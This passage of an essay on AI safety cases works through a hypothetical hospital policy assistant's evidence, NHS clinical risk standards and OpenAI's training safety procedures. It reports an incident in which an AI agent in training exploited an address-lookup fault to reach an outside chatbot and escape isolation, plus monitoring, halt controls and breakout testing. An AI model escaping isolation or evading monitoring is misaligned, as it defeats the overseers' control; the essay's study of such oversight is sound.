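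Staff on six wards then use the adjusted assistant for three months and ask it 12,000 questions. The people responsible for each policy compare a random 2,000 of the responses with the rule in force, which may differ from the page the assistant retrieved. They find eight harmful errors, including three in which the assistant accurately repeated an out-of-date page.

To measure how many harmful errors the reviewers miss, the team plants 40 among the responses, and the reviewers catch 34 (85%). Correcting for missed errors gives an estimated rate of 8/(2,000 × 0.85), or about 0.5%, with an upper bound of about 0.85%. The first half of the claim now has good support on these six wards, provided that natural errors are as easy to spot as planted ones.

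A rate of 0.5% still means nearly 60 harmful errors in three months. Whether that is acceptable depends on how staff manage without the assistant, so the team randomly assigns 20 other wards to use either the assistant or the old search. The team then gives 400 staff the same ten scenarios and records what they would do. Staff choose an unsafe action in 3% of scenarios with the assistant and 6% without it.

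The supplier's argument counted the link under each answer as a safeguard, because staff could use it to check the policy. The trial also showed that staff opened the link for only one answer in five, so the team removes this safeguard from the argument. Removing it doesn't affect the error rates already measured.

Scenarios cannot show whether fewer patients come to harm. One hospital might be unable to run a trial large enough to show this, since even the Nairobi trial was too small to detect a modest difference in deaths or admissions.

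After launch, a nurse reports that the assistant applied an adult rule to a child. The team can't estimate an error rate from one report, and a month without reports may mean only that staff didn't notice errors or were too busy to report them. But the team now knows what kind of error to look for. It searches the logs, finds 14 similar answers, and adds questions about children to its tests.

Then the supplier announces a new model. Lee and colleagues note that outside companies may update the models behind AI products without notice, which makes earlier evidence unreliable. The hospital's contract therefore requires a warning and lets it keep the old version until the new one passes. The team can't assume that the search will help the new model as much as the old one. On Das and colleagues' GDPR benchmark, switching retrievers helped GPT-4 but hurt GPT-5.

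A re-test can miss a moderate decline. If the new model doubled the rate of harmful errors from 0.4% to 0.8%, a test of 1,000 questions would still show four or fewer such errors about one time in ten. The hospital therefore also reviews a random sample of live answers for as long as it uses the assistant.

### What each kind of evidence costs

The estimates below for the invented hospital are rough. They assume that writing a question with its correct answer takes ten minutes and grading a response takes five.

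| Evidence | What it can show | What it cannot show | Staff time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ablation | How much one feature changes the error rate on the test questions | The error rate in use | 210 hours |
| Independent preregistered test | An error rate that the supplier could not tune for | Whether staff ask such questions | 250 hours |
| Unanswerable questions | How often the assistant answers when it should decline | How often such questions arise | 50 hours |
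| Sampled human review in use | The error rate on real questions | Very rare errors, or what staff did next | 170 hours |
| Comparison trial | Whether staff act more safely with the assistant than without it | Which feature made the difference | 400 hours, plus months of planning |
| Incident reports | Kinds of error that nobody expected | Any error rate | A few hours per report |
| Re-test after an update | A large change in the error rate | A small change, or new kinds of question | 85 hours per update |

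The planned work will take nearly 1,200 hours, or about seven months for one person. A small hospital could not spend that much time on a tool for looking up policies, but it doesn't have to do all the work itself. The supplier can pay for the ablation and an independent test once and give the results to every customer. Sampled review has to happen at each hospital, because each has its own policies and some of them will be out of date.

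With a small budget, I would start with the unanswerable questions and a small sample of real ones. In this example, fifty hours of testing with unanswerable questions exposed the largest source of harm. If 300 answers to real questions contained no harmful errors, the rule of three would put the harmful error rate below about 1%, but a single harmful error would mean checking more answers. The comparison trial can wait unless staff are likely to act on answers without checking them.

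### Proposals for AI safety cases

The hospital's case mostly covers one product in one setting. Habli and colleagues place this kind of argument inside a larger structure they call BIG (balanced, integrated and grounded). Its four connected parts cover ethics, the wider system, any models trained for a specific purpose, and any general-purpose model.

In the hospital example, the argument about the general-purpose model would cover the LLM's own risks and safeguards, using evidence such as the results of testers' attacks. The argument about purpose-specific models would cover the classifier that recognises dose questions. Most of the defeaters belong to the argument about the wider system, which includes the wards, policies and staff.

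The ethical argument covers a conflict between checking for errors and protecting staff privacy, which the error rates don't measure. Sampled review requires someone to read what staff ask, and a nurse may hesitate to ask about the policy on reporting a colleague if a manager might read the question. The team could remove names and exclude sensitive subjects from the sample, but then it would know less about errors in those subjects. Habli and colleagues want such trade-offs stated openly and discussed with the people they affect.

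They also distinguish "upstream" safety cases, which address whether a frontier model is dangerous to society, from "downstream" ones, which address a particular use. Most recent work on frontier AI is upstream. A hospital cannot rely on an upstream case, because evidence that a model won't help anyone build a weapon has no bearing on whether it misreads a table of infusion rates.

Lee and colleagues offer reusable templates for structuring a safety case. One template is for systems that have no agreed correct answer to test against. The developer argues instead that the new system is no worse than the existing one. The comparison trial works similarly. The weakness, as Lee and colleagues acknowledge, is that nobody may ever have shown the existing system to be safe. If staff using the old search had chosen an unsafe action in 30% of scenarios, being no worse would be a poor standard.

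They also propose software that would update a case whenever a test or an incident changed the evidence, a checking tool for regulators, and a registry where oversight bodies could compare verified cases. These could help with the clerical work of a re-test, but people would still have to decide whether 1,000 questions were enough.

Templates can also make a weak case look complete. Feakins and colleagues criticise a published template for frontier AI that puts evidence directly beneath the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks, without explaining why the evidence supports the claim. The hospital would make the same mistake if it wrote "the assistant is safe" and attached the supplier's test results without explaining why the supplier's test questions resemble those its own staff ask.

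### Safety cases in English hospitals

In England, a manufacturer of health software may already have to write a safety case. The standard DCB0129 covers manufacturers, and DCB0160 covers the organisations that use their products. NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160* explains that a manufacturer must manage clinical risks, keep safety documents and appoint a clinical safety officer. The NHS's *DCB standards vs ISO 14971* adds that the manufacturer must share its clinical safety case report with the organisation deploying the product. Under ISO 14971, the international standard for managing the risks of medical devices, the manufacturer could keep the equivalent documents private.

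This lets an English hospital ask for the supplier's argument, look for defeaters, and compare the supplier's assumptions with what happens on its own wards. For example, if the supplier assumes that staff will check every link, the hospital can find out whether they do. The American customers in the earlier cases seem to have lacked this chance to examine the supplier's argument.

The standards date from 2009 and their current versions from 2018, before products like this assistant existed. NHS England acknowledges that the standards do not adequately address the risks of AI. In 11 focus groups it held in 2025, participants wanted the standards to remain mandatory but found the compliance checks insufficient. They also asked for stronger monitoring after a product goes into use. For an LLM product, that monitoring would have to include something like the sampled review.

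Although the standards are described as "mandatory", the law requires health bodies only to "have regard to" the current ones, which leaves some room to depart from them. Parliament has since created a power to require compliance, and in February 2026 extended it to IT suppliers, but NHS England expects to use the power only for future versions. NHS England's *Clinical risk management* (2018), the page for DCB0129, listed the old version as active during a consultation that ran until 11 September 2026. No revised version seems to have appeared since.

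### OpenAI's safety cases for training

OpenAI has begun to apply the idea to models still in training. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which it published on 28 September 2026, argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores on its attempts. The company called full safety cases "an aspirational north star" and doubted that they could yet be as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

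*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a report by 卜 on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, describes OpenAI's procedure. After the team responsible for a run has written its case, a colleague looks for flaws in it, assesses the risk independently, and writes a dissent report, to which the team has to respond. Senior leaders then review the case, and each of them can veto the run. OpenAI is also supposed to have a plan ready to pause every affected run if someone later discovers a flaw that undermines the case, such as a new security hole.

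OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from 18 November, covers models from training to release. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before the model moves from research to use by staff, and again before release. During research, OpenAI relies mainly on isolating and monitoring the model, because it does not yet trust the model's training to prevent harm.

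The argument that a system is safe because it is isolated rests on design, and an incident on 20 September was a defeater for it. An AI agent in training used a fault in the system that looks up internet addresses to send questions to an outside chatbot. Monitoring software detected this within 15 minutes and a person began to investigate three minutes later, but the job ran for about two and a half hours before anyone stopped it. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October, and added two independent layers of blocking.

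OpenAI also built a central control that halts a model's output within 35 seconds of an order. This shortens only the last step, since a person or a program still has to notice the problem and give the order. OpenAI looks for further defeaters by having its strongest models repeatedly try to break out of the isolation. Failed attempts are evidence that the isolation withstands those particular attacks, but a stronger model may find another way out.

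### When a safety case becomes paperwork

A safety case can fail even when it has all the right headings. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod with a recent safety case caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's 2009 Nimrod Review found that the people who prepared the case had widely assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because the type had flown for 30 years. They had treated the case as a box-ticking exercise and missed the danger that destroyed the aircraft.

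Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argued in 2011 that safety cases themselves encourage this bias. People asked to show that a system is safe tend to look for supporting evidence and may discount evidence against it. Leveson recommended asking engineers to find out how the system could cause harm. A supplier that starts from "it has RAG and a filter" is open to the same bias, because it will naturally choose test questions that show the search and the filter working.

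Habli and colleagues, who work on safety cases, accept much of this criticism. They acknowledge that a safety case can become a bureaucratic exercise that does little for safety, and report that critics have found no robust evidence that safety cases work as a way of regulating. Industries have adopted them mainly because they seem sensible. This is a weakness in a method that requires evidence for safety claims, so a buyer should examine a supplier's safety case rather than treat it as a certificate.

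Feakins and colleagues call the failure "paper safety". They discuss an objection from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who thinks that safety cases harm developers' reasoning and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. They reply that a proper safety case involves collecting evidence about risks, from the start of development until the system is retired. This addresses the complaint about documents written just before release, but it addresses Leveson's less well, because a team can collect evidence for years and still prefer evidence that supports its case.

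An explicit search for defeaters is a more direct reply. If the authors have to list the ways they could be wrong, a reader can see which ones they answered and which they never considered. The hospital's list would have been useful even without results, because the supplier's customers would have seen from it that nobody had tested unanswerable questions. But authors can choose defeaters they know they can answer, so someone else has to add to the list.

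OpenAI's dissent reports and vetoes address this, though the dissenter and the leaders all work for the company whose training run they might stop. The procedure also gives auditors access to check the case. The procedure's value will depend partly on whether employees feel free to write an unwelcome report.

OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in October 2026. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter to the company's oversight bodies, they wrote that the firings had made former colleagues afraid to speak. Jasmine Wang had co-led the safety cases programme. OpenAI told the Associated Press that the three had committed a "breach of trust" over sensitive information, and that the firings were not about safety concerns or speaking out. Even if OpenAI is right, an employee who believes the letter may write a milder dissent.

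The hospital can get a more independent review for less money than its comparison trial cost. It could ask another hospital's clinical safety officer to look for flaws in the case, give that person the logs and the failed tests, and let them choose any new questions. Before the review starts, the hospital should also write down which results would make it withdraw the assistant. Otherwise a team that has spent 1,200 hours on the case will be tempted to dismiss a bad result.
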